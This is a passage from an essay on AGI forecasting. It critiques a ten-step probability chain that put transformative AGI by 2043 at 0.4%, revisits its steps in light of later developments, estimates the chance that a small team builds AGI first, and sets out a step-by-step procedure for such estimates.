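| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | New chip factories take three to five years to build |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | Governments would fear unemployment and threats to security |
| AI does not cause the delay itself | 90% | Early AGI might advise people to slow down |
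| War does not cause too long a delay | 70% | China might invade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each carry a 5% risk |
| An economic depression does not | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance, and half of them would cause too long a delay |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

Their target is harder to reach than AGI defined by cognitive work, because it includes physical labour and requires the systems to be in use on a large scale. Without the steps on robots and mass production, the same figures give 1.4%.

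#### Why long chains give small numbers

The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, and 0.58 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.4%. That mean would have to be 79% for a final figure of 10%, and 93% for even odds. Few people are comfortable giving 93% to ten uncertain steps in a row, so almost any long chain ends in a small number. Small errors also compound. If every probability should have been a tenth higher (66% instead of 60%, for instance), the result would be 2.6 times as large.

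Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the danger with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 75%.

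Silver knew that each probability should assume success at the earlier stages. This is hard to do properly, because someone who imagines Trump winning four stages rarely changes their view of him as much as they would after seeing it happen. It may also be possible to skip a stage. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and again when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay appeared on a forum under the title *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. He objected that Yudkowsky had called the method a fallacy on the basis of two examples. Companies routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the probabilities of each step, and this works better than guessing the total. But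 those companies can measure each step on thousands of customers, which nobody can do for AGI.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about the opposite error, in which forecasters list many routes to an outcome instead of many obstacles. A forecaster who gives ten independent routes a 10% chance each would put the chance of success at 65%, even if most of the routes are far-fetched.

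#### The objections and the replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected critics to call their framework a trick, on the grounds that long chains of probabilities must give tiny results. They replied that their steps don't depend on any particular design for AGI and that their probabilities were conditional. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. They also applied nearly the same steps to the year 2100 and got 41%, so the method can produce a large number. That is a good answer to the objection about long chains, but it doesn't show that their figures for 2043 were right.

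They added that 0.4% is less confident than it looks. For a weighted 20-sided die, 5% is a better first guess for any one face than 50%, and they listed twenty ways transformative AGI might fail to arrive. But anyone can make such a list longer, and if someone else listed twenty ways it could succeed, the first guess would be 50% again.

A critic commenting on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argued that most of its steps are not strictly necessary. A student taking five exams may have only a 1 in 32 chance of beating the average in all five, but the chance of an above-average total is about one half, because good results can make up for bad ones. In the same way, better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI can make up for clumsy robots. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional, but the critic was right that this doesn't solve the problem,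 because multiplying them still counts a shortfall in one step as failure even when success elsewhere would compensate.

Sanders suggested that their biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up AI research, and the critic agreed. If AI improves itself quickly, several of the steps become easier at once, so their argument about ten probabilities is largely about this one question. The estimates of r concern the same question.

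Another critic noticed that the chain includes events that could delay AGI but no events, such as an economic boom, that could bring it forward. The critic added three, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI by 2043, and the total rose from 0.4% to 14.2%. This probably overstates the effect, since the critic conceded that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to put back on course. Even at 1% each, the total is about 3%. The authors also accepted the critic's point that their estimate for war might be too high, because if chip production had grown enormously, as an earlier step requires, less of it would depend on Taiwan.

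The chain also lacks a starting probability. At the end of 2022, Davidson's formula gave ordinary AGI a 5.2% chance of arriving within twenty years. Lowering that to the chain's 0.4% requires evidence about 14 times more probable if AGI will not arrive by 2043 than if it will. The chain's stricter target explains part of the gap. The rest has to come from facts like the slow progress of driverless cars, which seem too weak to account for it alone.

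#### The steps after three and a half years

The forecast still has sixteen years to run, but some steps now look easier than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that something fundamental was missing from the algorithms, and gave the example of driverless cars, which had not affected the market for taxi drivers. Waymo now provides hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century. The 60% estimate was probably too low, although models still fail at much ordinary office work.

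The evidence on learning is mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that an AI chef that improves a soufflé after each attempt cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person. Developers have since avoided this limit in programming, where a computer can check huge numbers of attempts in parallel. Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback a task provides seems to best predict where AI improves fastest. This roughly matches what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared for jobs with slow or vague feedback.

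Their cost figure depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, which now looks like a poor guide to what useful AI needs. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations each, so writing 100 tokens a second takes about 7 × 10^12 operations a second. That is less than a ten-millionth of the low end of their estimate. V3 is not AGI, but it writes competent text and code. They were right to be cautious about hardware. Wiblin notes that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, after a decade in which computing became about 30% cheaper each year.

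Money for chips has arrived sooner than some people feared. Companies are spending about $600 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026, and the world's supply of AI compute is tripling every year, according to Wiblin. But the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, which could limit chip production later.

No war, pandemic or depression has stopped AI development so far. If the risk of war is spread evenly over the period, getting through the first three and a half years raises the probability that war won't derail development from 70% to about 75%. Pressure to slow down has grown, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have called for an international effort to develop ways of managing the pace of AI development.

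Suppose we revise the first three steps to 80%, 60% and 40%, raise chip and power production to 65%, use 75% for war and leave out robots. The product is still only 5%. Someone who finds this too low should question the structure before raising the numbers again, because the chain doesn't let success in one area make up for failure in another.

### The same calculation for a small team

The small-team question needs a different starting figure because it is about who will build AGI, not when. That figure is the share of hard technologies whose first useful version came from a small group. It would include the Wrights' aeroplane but not the atomic bomb. Nobody has counted a fair sample, so any figure is a guess. If we guess one in five, the starting odds are 1 to 4.

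The relevant evidence is also different. Proofs of famous theorems are weak evidence about team size, but the growth in spending matters. Greenblatt's ratio of 2 to 1 lowers the 20% to 11%. Someone who gives more weight to the rise in the cost of a leading model, from about $1,000 of hardware to over $100 million, might use 5 to 1, which gives 5%. Using both ratios would be double counting, because companies' spending and the cost of their models are largely the same fact.

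These are the chances that a small team builds the first AGI, if anyone does. To get the chance that one does so by 2036, we multiply them by the chance that AGI arrives by then. The engineer's 30% chance of AGI by 2036, multiplied by a 5% chance that a small team is first, gives 1.5%. The auditor's 5%, multiplied by an 11% chance that a small team is first, gives about 0.6%.

Small teams' share probably depends on when AGI arrives. If it comes soon, it will most likely come from today's expensive methods, whereas a later arrival leaves more time to find a cheaper one. Greenblatt gives 65% odds that AGI will come from scaled-up language models if it arrives before 2035. That leaves 35% for all other routes, many of which would also need a large company. If small teams could manage a quarter of those routes, their share would be about 9%.

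### A procedure for making the estimate

1. Write down the event and the deadline, including what the system must be able to do and at what cost.
2. Choose the reference classes before looking up their results. Calculate a figure for each, average them and keep the weights on record.
3. Turn the average into odds.
4. List what is known about AI that might change the odds, in both directions. Cross out anything that was equally true of the earlier technologies or that the starting figure already counts.
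5. Group the facts that share a cause, and give each group a single likelihood ratio.
6. For each ratio, write down how probable the evidence is if the event happens by the deadline and how probable it is otherwise. Remember the futures in which it happens soon after the deadline.
7. Multiply the odds by the ratios, then repeat with the highest and lowest ratios that seem defensible. Report the range as well as the central figure.
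8. If the answer feels wrong, work out what ratio the preferred answer would need, and look for evidence that strong.
9. Decide now which observations would change the estimate, and in which direction.

The last step makes it harder to explain away bad news. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how specific such a record can be. It treats continued growth in the length of programming tasks AI can complete as a reason to expect fast progress to last, but also notes that the first stage of training seems to bring smaller gains than it used to. The table lists observations that should matter from the end of 2026.

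| Observation | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance that a small team builds it first |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's model does an unfamiliar office job for six months to an employee's standard | Up a lot | Down |
| Task lengths keep doubling every few months on messy work as well as programming | Up | Little change |
| Models start choosing research directions that prove better than people's | Up a lot | Down |
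| AI proves another famous theorem | Little change, because it is no longer surprising | Little change |
| Test scores rise for two years, but rare serious mistakes on long tasks do not become rarer | Down | Up slightly |
| Larger training runs stop producing much better models | Down | Up, because a new method may be missing |
| Agents do far more of the research, but models improve no faster | Down | Little change |
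| Investors cut spending on chips sharply | Down | Up slightly |
| A little-known group beats the leading models at valuable work using a few dozen chips | Up | Up a lot |
| War halts chip production in Taiwan for years | Down | Up slightly |
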